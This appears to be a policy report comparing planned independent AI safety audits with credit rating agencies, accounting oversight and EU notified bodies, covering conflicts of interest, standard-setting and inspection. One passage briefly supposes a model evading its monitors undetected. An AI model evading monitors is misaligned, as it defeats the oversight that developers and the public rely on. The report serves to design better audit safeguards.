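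The European Union began regulating the agencies in 2009. They may not advise a company they rate on its structure, assets or activities, and their analysts may not recommend how to design a structured security that the agency will rate. Since 2011, a single European authority has supervised the agencies. Rules added in 2013 require issuers to obtain two ratings for structured securities and to change agencies periodically for some of the most complex ones. The 2013 rules also let investors sue agencies over serious breaches.

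The US Justice Department also sued S&P in 2013, alleging that business relationships with investment banks had influenced its ratings, and S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015. Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million, roughly a third of its ratings division's 2014 revenue. Neither company admitted breaking the law, and Moody's said it stood behind the integrity of its ratings. The payments came eight to ten years after the downgrades began, by which time many of the people responsible for the ratings had probably left their jobs.

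SEC staff now examine every registered agency each year. In 2013, they found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that four smaller ones had failed to separate analysts from the business side (Carrier Management, 2013). The January 2025 staff report (SEC, 2025) contains fewer failures of that kind, but the reports do not use a consistent measure, so the difference may not reflect a real improvement. The 2025 report describes apparent violations at eight of the ten agencies, ranging from badly formatted disclosures to serious conflicts of interest.

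At one large agency, an analyst voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. The agency reported this itself, held a new vote and dismissed the analyst. At a small agency, an employee involved in sales told an analyst that many ratings needed action, and a committee then met at short notice to act on them. The agency denied that the employee was trying to influence the ratings but conceded that such conversations could look improper. It warned and retrained the employee.

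Agencies must also record why a rating for an asset-backed security differs materially from the one their model implied. This addresses the kind of adjustment that Griffin and Tang studied, because an inspector can read the reason and challenge it. Staff found that one large and one medium-sized agency had failed to keep such a record. The medium-sized agency argued that the model was not a substantial part of its process, but the staff disagreed. An equivalent rule would require AI auditors to write down why they overrode a test result, which would take little work.

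These examinations still cannot show whether ratings are accurate. The SEC remains barred from judging agencies' methods, and its staff warn that registration is not a "seal of approval". Over about five years, several committees at one medium-sized agency failed to notice that they had left out a method the agency's own rules required. SEC staff could criticise that omission, but they could not have criticised the agency for consistently applying a bad method.

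Ratings also keep much of their legal force in insurance, which American states regulate. Insurers can hold less capital against highly rated investments, and state regulators have accepted ratings from any agency registered with the SEC. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state regulators, has acknowledged that this may amount to "blind reliance". In 2024 it adopted a procedure for replacing individual ratings that it considers unreasonable.

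Many of the ratings insurers use are now private, so outsiders cannot check them. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. Fitch has questioned the reliability of these ratings, citing a study that found smaller agencies rated more generously. The study's publisher later withdrew it, and Kroll Bond Rating Agency accused Fitch of misleading the market by relying on it. Kroll says it uses the same methods and controls for private ratings as for public ones. SEC staff do not say which side is right, but they think agencies compete more intensely to please clients when ratings are private. Confidential AI audits would create a similar problem, since other experts could not challenge a lenient result.

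### How similar are AI audits?

The comparison with credit rating agencies fits some AI evaluators much better than others. Developers that hire an external auditor under the White House commitments will choose and presumably pay the auditor, as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. METR takes no money from developers, so studies of the issuer-pays model have little bearing on it. METR does depend on access to models, but rating agencies have no closely equivalent dependence.

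An AI auditor is likely to depend more heavily on each client than a large rating agency does. A rating agency can have thousands of clients, although a few large banks may bring in much of its most profitable work. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI might have six. If each paid the same fee, each would provide about 17% of its income, above the SEC's 10% limit on a rating agency's income from one client. The auditor would need at least eleven equal clients to stay below that limit. A similar limit for AI would favour big accounting firms with other income, and might exclude the specialists who know most about the models. The SEC has faced the same problem on a smaller scale, and once gave Kroll a temporary exemption from its limit.

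The failure of an AI safeguard may stay hidden for longer than the failure of a credit rating. Investors find out within days when a company misses a bond payment, though rising house prices concealed the faults in mortgage ratings for years because borrowers in difficulty could refinance or sell. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to report it, and a developer may not discover that a model has evaded its monitors. Reputation, which did too little to discipline the rating agencies, would then be an even weaker check in AI.

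Baghai and Becker could test for inflated ratings because they had enough defaults, about 700 in nearly 19,000 yearly observations of companies. Frontier developers release far fewer models, and serious incidents are rare and hard to attribute to a particular fault, so nobody will soon be able to calculate whether models that passed a lenient audit cause more harm. But researchers could copy the other half of the study if two auditors examined the same model and disclosed what else they sold to its developer. A consistent difference in their findings would be informative, though it would not reveal a weak standard, since both auditors would apply the same one.

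A change in a bond's rating can immediately affect who may legally own it and how much capital they need. AI audits do not yet have such automatic effects. Illinois's planned yearly audit, for example, does not award a grade that lets a developer's customers take greater risks. Harmonised standards in the EU come closer, because meeting one brings a legal presumption of conformity. If insurers lowered premiums for models that pass an audit, or if courts treated a pass as proof that a company using the model had been careful, the model's users would have their own reasons to want an easy audit, much as buyers of mortgage securities had reasons to want a AAA rating.

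## What happened when financial auditors consulted for clients and wrote their own standards?

Until 2002, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, wrote the standards for auditing public companies. The large accounting firms followed those standards when they audited companies, and they also sold consulting to many of the same companies.

Under a programme attached to the AICPA, each large firm also had another firm review its quality controls every three years. A reviewing firm had little reason to be harsh, because a rival would soon review it too. Deloitte completed a review of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, around the time Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and found Andersen's controls adequate.

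In 2000, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt proposed barring firms from auditing and consulting for the same client. In *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?*, an article in a campaigning magazine, Cray blames the proposal's failure on members of Congress who threatened to cut off the SEC's funding. The SEC settled for a smaller reform that made companies disclose what they paid their auditors for consulting.

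### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients. According to a report by the U.S. Senate (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting in 2000, or $1 million a week in total. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, and Enron called the combination "an integrated audit".

Andersen advised Enron on some of the deals it later audited, including four known as the Raptors. Enron owned volatile investments and would have had to report a loss when they fell in value. It set up four separate entities that promised to cover those losses, but they had little to pay with except claims on Enron's own shares. Enron used the Raptors to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its accounts within a year, before the investments and the shares fell together and the promises became worthless.

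Andersen earned about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors and, as auditor, accepted Enron's accounting for them. In September 2001, Andersen concluded that a method it had supported broke accounting rules. The next month Enron recorded a loss of about $710 million and cut its reported shareholder equity by $1.2 billion.

Most directors whom Senate staff interviewed had not worried that Andersen might be too close to Enron's management. The chairman of the board's audit committee saw a significant benefit in having Andersen help design complex deals from the start. A former SEC chief accountant and a retired chief executive, who testified to the Senate as experts, called the integrated audit a "terrible idea" and a "horrible practice".

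Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001) reported that Andersen told Congress it had made "honest errors", including a mistaken professional judgement about one partnership. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it gave up its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, too late to save the firm. The charge concerned the documents, so no court ruled that consulting fees had corrupted the audit.

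The Enron case is good evidence that self-review happened, but it cannot show how much difference the consulting made. The audit fees alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy. In March 2001, Andersen removed a senior partner from an oversight role at Enron's request, and a client could apply that kind of pressure without buying consulting services. Enron's directors share the blame, because they knew about and approved much of the risky accounting. Most large American companies also bought other services from their auditors at the time without collapsing.

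The Enron case is even weaker evidence about who should write standards. Andersen concluded that the Raptor accounting broke existing rules, so lenient rules were not the main problem there. Peer review is stronger evidence against the old system, because the profession's own reviewers had just approved Andersen's controls.

### What Congress and the EU changed

In July 2002 the U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which dealt with consulting and standard-setting separately. Section 201 bans auditors from selling certain services to public companies they audit. The SEC's detailed rules, which FindLaw summarises, divide these services into ten categories, most of which have a close equivalent in AI.

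| Service an auditor may not sell to its audit client | Comparable service to an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Keeping the developer's records of safety tests |
| Designing financial information systems | Building its software for testing or monitoring models |
| Appraisals and valuations | Estimating how much a safeguard reduces risk |
| Actuarial services | Calculating the chance of an accident for its risk report |
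| Internal auditing | Running its internal safety reviews |
| Management functions | Deciding whether a model is ready for release |
| Human resources | Recruiting its head of safety |
| Broker-dealer and investment services | Helping it to raise money |
| Legal services | Advising it on how to comply with a safety law |
| Expert services unrelated to the audit | Arguing its case before a regulator |

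The auditor may still sell other services, including most tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. Under section 203, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to colleagues after five years, but the client can keep the same firm indefinitely.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation under SEC supervision. The Board took over writing auditing standards and replaced peer review with its own inspections. Each year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. Public companies and brokers fund the Board through a compulsory fee, so it does not have to win business from the firms it inspects.

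Exactly two of the Board's five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of them chairs the Board, that person must not have practised for at least five years before taking office. Members work full time and may not receive money from an accounting firm, apart from a fixed pension. Congress so kept some accounting expertise on the Board while denying accountants a majority.

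The Board writes standards and inspects compliance with them, but it does not sell audits or advice. Its inspectors can therefore report a weak standard without losing a client, though the colleagues who wrote it might still be reluctant to admit its flaws.

The EU adopted reforms in 2014, and most took effect in June 2016. They apply mainly to the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. An auditor's income from a client for permitted non-audit services may not exceed 70% of the average yearly audit fee the client paid over the previous three years. If Enron's audit fees had averaged $25 million, the cap would have been $17.5 million, about $9.5 million less than Enron spent on consulting in 2000.

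The EU also bans many services outright, and it goes further than the United States on rotation by generally requiring companies to change their audit firm after ten years. Member states may allow longer if the company puts the work out to tender or hires two auditors jointly. But the EU did not create a European body to write auditing standards, and most member states use international standards from a private board that the accountants' global federation long hosted. Europe therefore restricted consulting more tightly than the United States did, but did less to take standard-setting away from the profession.

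### Did consulting make audits worse?

The SEC's disclosure rule gave researchers data on thousands of companies, and their first results conflicted. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) studied profits, which depend partly on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Researchers predict how much these estimates should affect profit at a given kind of company, and treat an unexplained difference from that prediction as a possible sign of manipulation. Frankel and colleagues found larger differences at companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services. Those companies were also more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts.

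Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that a client will survive the next year must say so in a "going-concern" opinion, which can frighten lenders and investors. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, auditors who earned higher consulting fees should have issued fewer of these warnings. DeFond and colleagues found no link between the fees and the warnings, and suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the influence of the fees.

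In 2004 William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that had corrected their published accounts with similar companies that had not. They obtained fee data from the accounting firms, broken down by type of service, for years before disclosure became compulsory. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or for internal auditing, two services that Congress had just banned auditors from selling to the companies they audit. Higher fees for unspecified other services had some link with more corrections. Higher fees for tax services were linked with fewer corrections, which fits the argument that what a firm learns from other work for a client helps it audit that client.

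The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An auditor might let a client adjust its reported profit by a cent per share, which is hard to prove wrong, but still issue a warning when bankruptcy is likely and a lawsuit would follow. Studies that count corrections also miss the errors nobody found.

As with tax advice, companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways that affect their accounts, such as by growing faster. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) adjusted for companies' financial performance and found no systematic evidence that non-audit fees had compromised auditors. The finding by Frankel and colleagues therefore depends heavily on how researchers estimate normal profits.

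This research gives little support to the idea that consulting commonly ruined audits. It is weaker evidence about rare disasters, because one collapse like Enron's hardly changes an average across thousands of companies. Congress could reasonably ban a service that does no measurable harm in most years if it occasionally contributes to a collapse. The same reasoning would apply to AI, where the main purpose of an audit is to prevent rare but very serious failures.

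### Did inspections make audits better?

The evidence that inspections improve audits is stronger. Some countries refused to let the Board inspect their auditors, even those whose clients had shares listed in America. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the Board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that exclude American inspectors may differ in other ways, but this comparison is more informative than looking at audits before and after 2002.

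Inspections began at different times for different auditors, and Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) used those differences to study the effect of inspections. After an auditor's inspections began, share prices reacted more strongly to its clients' profit announcements, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

These results concern inspection, not who writes the standards. The Board began by adopting the AICPA's existing standards and replaced some of them very slowly. In 2024, the SEC noted that the rules on firms' quality control were still the ones the AICPA had written decades earlier. Audits could therefore improve after 2002 even though accountants had written much of the text inspectors applied.

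### The KPMG leak

Public inspection did not remove career ties between inspectors and audit firms. According to an SEC order, KPMG hired an employee from the Board in 2015, and senior KPMG staff then used confidential Board information to improve the firm's inspection results. Prosecutors alleged that another Board employee, who had been passed over for promotion, took the list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2017 and sent it, along with a CV, to a former colleague at the firm.

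KPMG staff knew which audits the inspectors would choose, so they could go back over those files. According to The Accountant, the scheme ended after a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on the list and reported it. In *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), the SEC announced that KPMG had settled charges that it altered past audit work and that its staff cheated on training exams.

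The criminal cases later failed. An appeals court ruled in an unrelated case that advance news of a regulator's plans was not property, and the government then conceded that it had not proved the Board's information was property either (King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*). Courts also threw out the convictions of people who had pleaded guilty (Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*). These rulings concerned what counts as fraud and left the SEC's settlement with KPMG in place.

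Prosecutors said KPMG was trying to recover from several years of poor inspection results. If so, inspections mattered enough to the firm that its staff cheated on them. The Board was vulnerable because its inspectors needed auditing experience and could expect their best-paid future jobs to be at the firms they inspected. An AI inspectorate would probably recruit from developers and evaluators and face the same problem. It could reduce the damage by choosing audits at random shortly before each visit and saving copies of the files before announcing its choice.

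### The Board in 2026

In 2025, the House passed a provision to abolish the Board, but the Senate removed it. The Board then cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million, and its members' pay by about half (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025)). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that the Board's mission "remains crucial", CFO Dive reported. The SEC also replaced all but one of the Board's members. According to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, similar turnover has followed earlier changes of administration.

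The large firms' inspection results have improved sharply. In 2023 inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms, meaning the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. George Kramer, a former lawyer for the Board, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the larger fall.

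Kramer suspects that the Board has become more lenient, perhaps by removing findings after firms challenged them, but admits that this is speculation. The Board's staff reported in October that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms. Either leniency or better audits would produce the same published figures, and a change in which audits inspectors selected could also contribute. The law keeps firms' challenges to draft findings confidential, so the Board may be unable to answer Kramer even if the improvement is real.

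The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired in 2019 after 40 years at Ernst & Young (Bramwell, 2026, *Logothetis ‘Deeply Honored’ to Be Chosen to Lead PCAOB*). The time since then satisfies the five-year rule. The chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant also came from the firm, and Kramer asks whether all three stepped aside from decisions on its inspection. These ties are not evidence that anyone changed a finding, but a public record of recusals would show whether they did step aside, without revealing audit details.

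In September the Board also weakened its new quality-control standard before it took effect. The 2024 version required firms with more than 100 public clients to appoint an independent outside reviewer to evaluate the firms' judgements about their own quality controls. Firms complained that qualified people were hard to find, and the Board removed the requirement. Logothetis argued that the reviewer might prefer to protect the relationship with the firm, which would choose and pay the reviewer and could dismiss them (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*).

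Much the same objection applies to any auditor whose client chooses and pays it, including most of the AI auditors that developers are now preparing to hire. But the objection is at least as good a reason to have someone else appoint the reviewer as it is to have no reviewer. Members of the Board's investor advisory group wanted to keep some form of independent challenge. George Botic, the only Board member who stayed on from the previous Board, voted for the changes as a whole but doubted that the cost would be significant for the five largest firms.

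Other evidence from 2026 is mixed, and it is too early to tell whether the Board has become captured. The Board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). It also appointed twelve outsiders to advise on redesigning inspections, including people from audit firms, companies and an investors' network. But the Board still inspects and punishes auditors. In November it carried out its largest ever mass revocation of audit firms' registrations and announced new enforcement units (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

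### Two remedies for AI

Restricting consulting and moving standard-setting to a public body solve different problems. Suppose a public board took over the AI safety standard but Larkfield could still advise the developers it audited. Larkfield's director could no longer push through a 90% threshold when the evidence supported 99%, but its auditors would still be judging their colleagues' work. If Larkfield instead stopped advising its audit clients but kept its committee seat, its audits would become more independent, but the threshold would stay too low.

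A fee cap reduces the financial temptation but still allows self-review. In the earlier example, Larkfield stood to gain $1.8 million by shading an audit. A 70% cap would cut its advisory fees from $5 million to $700,000 and its expected gain to $510,000, which is less than the expected penalty of $1 million. But Larkfield could still earn that $700,000 by designing the test it later audits. For AI, a ban on designing tests and safeguards for audit clients therefore seems more important than a limit on total fees. Neither measure would help much if the audit fee were very large, as it was at Enron.

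Brundage and colleagues model their proposed "auditor of auditors" on the Board. The Board's history suggests some features worth copying, such as full-time members, a minority of seats for practitioners and a compulsory fee. Voluntary funding from AI companies would be a poor substitute for the fee, because a company could stop paying after a critical report.

The Board's pace would be much harder to accept in AI. The Board began consulting on its quality-control standard in 2019, proposed a text in 2022 and adopted it in 2024, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026. An AI board could issue temporary requirements as soon as a test stopped working. These would expire after a year unless the board confirmed them after public consultation.

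## How does the EU keep its notified bodies independent, and does it work?

The EU leaves much of its product certification to private firms. Before a company can sell a pacemaker or a gas boiler there, it usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to check such products against EU law. Responsibility for a product's safety passes through several hands:

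1. EU legislators set broad requirements, for example that an implant must not endanger patients.
2. European standards bodies turn these into detailed harmonised standards at the European Commission's request.
3. The manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body to assess the product, although it may assess many less risky products itself.
4. A national authority designates the notified body, monitors it and can withdraw its designation.

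Notified bodies therefore have the same basic conflict as credit rating agencies. A certificate from any of them is valid throughout the EU, so a manufacturer that finds one body too strict can try another in a different country.

### Certifiers may write standards but not give advice

The general rules come from the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template for EU laws on particular products. A notified body may not design, make, sell or maintain the products it assesses. It also may not do anything that could conflict with its independence as a certifier, "in particular" consultancy. The pay of its managers and assessors may not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. This rules out a bonus for passing a client's product, but the notified body still earns more if it keeps the client.

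The European Parliament and Council also set rules for the national authorities that designate notified bodies. An authority may not have a conflict of interest with these bodies or compete with them by selling assessments or consultancy. The officials who decide whether to designate a body must be different from those who assessed it.

The same template requires notified bodies to "participate in, or ensure that their assessment personnel are informed of" relevant standardisation work. A body can comply by keeping up with new standards or by sending staff to the committees that write them. EU law therefore allows a body to certify products against a standard it helped write, though it may not certify a product after advising the manufacturer on it.

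The AI Act follows the same pattern. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 31*, notified bodies may not provide consultancy that might conflict with their independence. They must also take part in European standards organisations, have someone represent them there, or stay "aware and up to date in respect of relevant standards".

The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 is stricter about advice. Its Annex VII also bars a notified body from having links with an organisation that sells such consultancy to manufacturers. Staff who worked for a manufacturer, or advised it on devices, may not assess that company's products for three years afterwards.

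The international standards for accrediting certifiers contain similar rules. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to product certification and ISO/IEC 17021-1 to management systems.

| Rules | Advice to clients | Waiting period after advice | Work on standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 768/2008/EC | Forbids it where it could conflict with independence | None specified | Take part or keep informed |
| Medical Devices Regulation, Annex VII | Forbids it, and links with firms that sell it | Three years for the staff concerned | Take part or keep informed |
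| AI Act, Article 31 | Forbids it where it might conflict with independence | None specified | Take part, have a representative or keep up to date |
| ISO/IEC 17065 (2012), clauses 4.2.6 and 4.2.10 | Forbids it for certification clients | The certifier or scheme sets it; two years is common | No ban |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), clauses 5.2.5 to 5.2.10 | Forbids all consultancy on management systems | At least two years is the recognised remedy | No ban |

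Under ISO/IEC 17065, individuals who advised on a product must wait two years before reviewing or deciding on its certification. ISO/IEC 17021-1 has a similar rule for individuals. It also covers certifiers whose sister company advised a client, which should wait at least two years before certifying that client's management system.

What counts as advice can be unclear, so the association of European accreditors has published a table of common activities (EA, 2020). The table treats research and development for a manufacturer as worse than consultancy, because the certifier is helping to develop the product. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids this under its ban on designing certified products. If the same reasoning applied to AI, Larkfield could not certify a developer's models after building the software that the developer uses to monitor them.

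Under these rules, Larkfield would have to choose between advising developers and certifying their products. If it chose certification, its director could stay on the standards committee and argue for a lenient threshold. The director could also stay if the firm chose advice, because the rules for notified bodies would no longer apply to it. The EU approach prevents one firm from holding all three roles, but it still allows a firm to help write standards while either advising developers or certifying their products.

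There are reasons to treat drafting standards more leniently than advising clients. A certifier sees where many manufacturers fail and can tell a committee which clauses are too vague to check. Competitors and national delegations can challenge its proposals, whereas its advice to a client may stay private. The Commission must also check that a harmonised standard satisfies its request before publishing the reference that gives the standard legal force. None of this helps much if the Commission's reviewers know less than the committee, which is a serious possibility in AI.

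### The PIP breast implants

In the worst known failure of a notified body's checks, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that it had secretly filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. At least 300,000 women around the world received PIP's implants. The failure had little to do with consultancy.

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had assessed PIP since 1997. It reviewed the implants' design documents and checked PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the design. Its auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. In March 2010, French inspectors alerted by reports of ruptures found the unauthorised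 silicone. A French court later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

PIP's purchasing records could have exposed the fraud sooner, because the company had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The central legal question became whether TÜV Rheinland should have looked at those records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what the law required.

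In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court held that national law determined when a patient could claim damages. The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

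A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which in May 2021 found that the company had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that it followed the rules, that its task did not include testing the implants, and that PIP deceived it as well as the patients.

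PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, but that does not show that the fees influenced the audits. A body with no financial interest could have followed the same procedures and missed the same fraud. The case is better evidence that an auditor needs to check the product as well as the paperwork. An AI developer could deceive an auditor in a similar way, by submitting a model with stronger safeguards than the one it releases.

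The Medical Devices Regulation closed several of these gaps. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples of its products. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a company has made or bought matches the number of devices it has finished. That check could have caught PIP. An AI auditor could similarly compare a digital fingerprint of the model it tested with that of the model on the developer's servers.

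### Inspecting the certifiers

PIP also raised doubts about the national authorities meant to supervise the notified bodies. Some were much stricter than others, and a government may be reluctant to close a certifier that brings business to its own country. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and *The Daily Telegraph* approached notified bodies with a fictitious hip implant with a dangerously flawed design, and found some willing to help it towards approval.

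In 2013, experts from the Commission and other EU countries began joining national authorities' inspections of the notified bodies for medical devices. These joint assessments made it harder for one country to protect a weak certifier. Inspectors found that some of the bodies' staff lacked expertise in the devices they reviewed, and that some bodies did not examine manufacturers' clinical evidence properly. National authorities stopped some bodies from issuing certificates or restricted what they could certify, and others gave up the work. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 in 2017.

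The 2017 regulation then required every remaining body to apply for a new designation. Only about 20 had received it when the regulation took effect in May 2021. Brexit added to the shortage by ending the EU status of British bodies. By October 2022, according to the Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new rules, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, to move to the new rules.

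The delay let many devices with certificates under the old, weaker rules stay on sale for years longer, so stricter supervision of certifiers postponed stricter assessment of some products. The supervision may still have been worthwhile, because closing the weakest bodies left manufacturers with fewer places to look for an easy certificate. But the evidence that joint assessments improved certification is weaker than the evidence for American inspections of financial auditors. Although the falling number of bodies shows that the joint assessments had consequences, nobody has isolated their effect on how many unsafe devices reached patients.

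Joint assessments, like inspections of audits, cannot reveal a weak standard. The EU deals with that problem separately by having the Commission check each harmonised standard.

### BSI as standards body and certifier

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is an example of an organisation that both helps draft standards and certifies against them. As the United Kingdom's national standards body, it runs the committees that write national standards and sends British experts to European and international ones. It also sells certification, testing and training, which bring in far more money than its standards do. Since Brexit, a Dutch subsidiary has acted as its notified body for the EU.

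BSI points to several separations between these businesses:

- Committees of outside experts, not its certification staff, decide what a British standard contains, and they work by consensus after public consultation.
- The certification business needs accreditation, so outside assessors check its impartiality.
- BSI will not certify a client's management system if another part of the group has provided consultancy on the same system.

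The last of these safeguards protects strongly against self-review because BSI turns down the work, whereas the Indian rating agencies relied on firewalls between subsidiaries. None of the three removes BSI's commercial interest in having more standards to certify against. But any accredited certifier can sell audits against a published standard, so BSI's competitors share that interest. BSI therefore has less reason to shape a clause for its own benefit than Larkfield would have if the clause required a test that only Larkfield sold.

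BSI already both publishes standards and certifies companies in AI. It certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. In 2025 it published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that carry out those audits, including BSI. An international committee wrote both standards, and BSI represented only one of many countries. The overlap is not evidence that BSI's certification business changed either text.

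### Which AI systems need a notified body?

Notified bodies will check only a small part of the AI that the EU regulates. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* sets out when a "high-risk" AI system needs one:

- **Biometric systems**, such as facial recognition, need one if the maker has not fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications that the Commission has adopted. If it has, it may assess the system itself.
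- **Systems in the Act's other listed areas**, such as recruitment and education, do not need one. Their makers assess themselves.
- **AI in products that already have their own safety laws**, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws, which often involves a notified body.

The maker can normally choose any notified body designated for the task. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

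The rule on biometric systems gives certifiers an unusual interest in the standards. Makers have to pay for an outside assessment while a standard is missing or incomplete, but once it is finished they can apply it and assess themselves. A certifier on JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, would therefore gain business from delay, and a maker on it would gain from getting an easy standard quickly. Many of the committee's members come from companies and consultancies, but there is no evidence that anyone on it has slowed the work for this reason.

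Work on the standards is late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, which covers AI providers' quality management systems, in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

Amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 (EUR-Lex) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because of this delay. They also reduced the range of products involved. For example, they moved machinery to a separate procedure, and AI that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

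| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's rules on notified bodies began to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules apply to the listed areas, including biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing product certifiers that assess AI to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |

There may not yet be any notified bodies designated under the AI Act. After legislators agreed on the amendments, Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation could begin only once the EU and its member states had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. In the meantime, bodies that already certify medical devices and some other products can assess the AI in those products if an authority has checked the bodies' independence and competence.

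Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, had already reported a warning from Team-NB that a shortage of certifiers could hinder the AI Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from quicker designation, but their concern fits what happened with medical devices after 2017. If the shortage recurs, legislators will again have to choose between a further delay and easier designation, which could let in certifiers with weaker safeguards against conflicts.

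The amendments also change who chooses the notified body in a few cases. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with those built into very large online platforms. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly.

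### Outside experts for general-purpose models

General-purpose models do not go through notified bodies, because a notified body certifies a product for a stated use, such as detecting tumours, and a general-purpose model has no single use to assess. The AI Act covers these models in a separate chapter and makes the Commission their only supervisor. A developer needs no certificate before releasing one. If a company builds a general-purpose model into a medical device, a notified body may assess the device, but its certificate does not cover the model's other uses.

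Harmonised standards could still give these developers a presumption of conformity, but according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. It instead directs developers to the Code of Practice, which does not create a legal presumption.

*Article 92* (European Commission) lets the AI Office test a model when a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run these tests. It will probably need them, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to a July report by Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

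*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how the European Commission must judge these experts' independence. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. Developers can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise.

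These rules are more flexible than the ban on consultancy for notified bodies. Suppose Larkfield advised OpenAI until six months ago and the Commission wants it to test an OpenAI model. The Commission must consider the contract, but the regulation does not automatically exclude Larkfield. Some discretion is useful because there are so few qualified evaluators, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it was used well, because the regulation does not require the Commission to publish the declarations or explain its choice.

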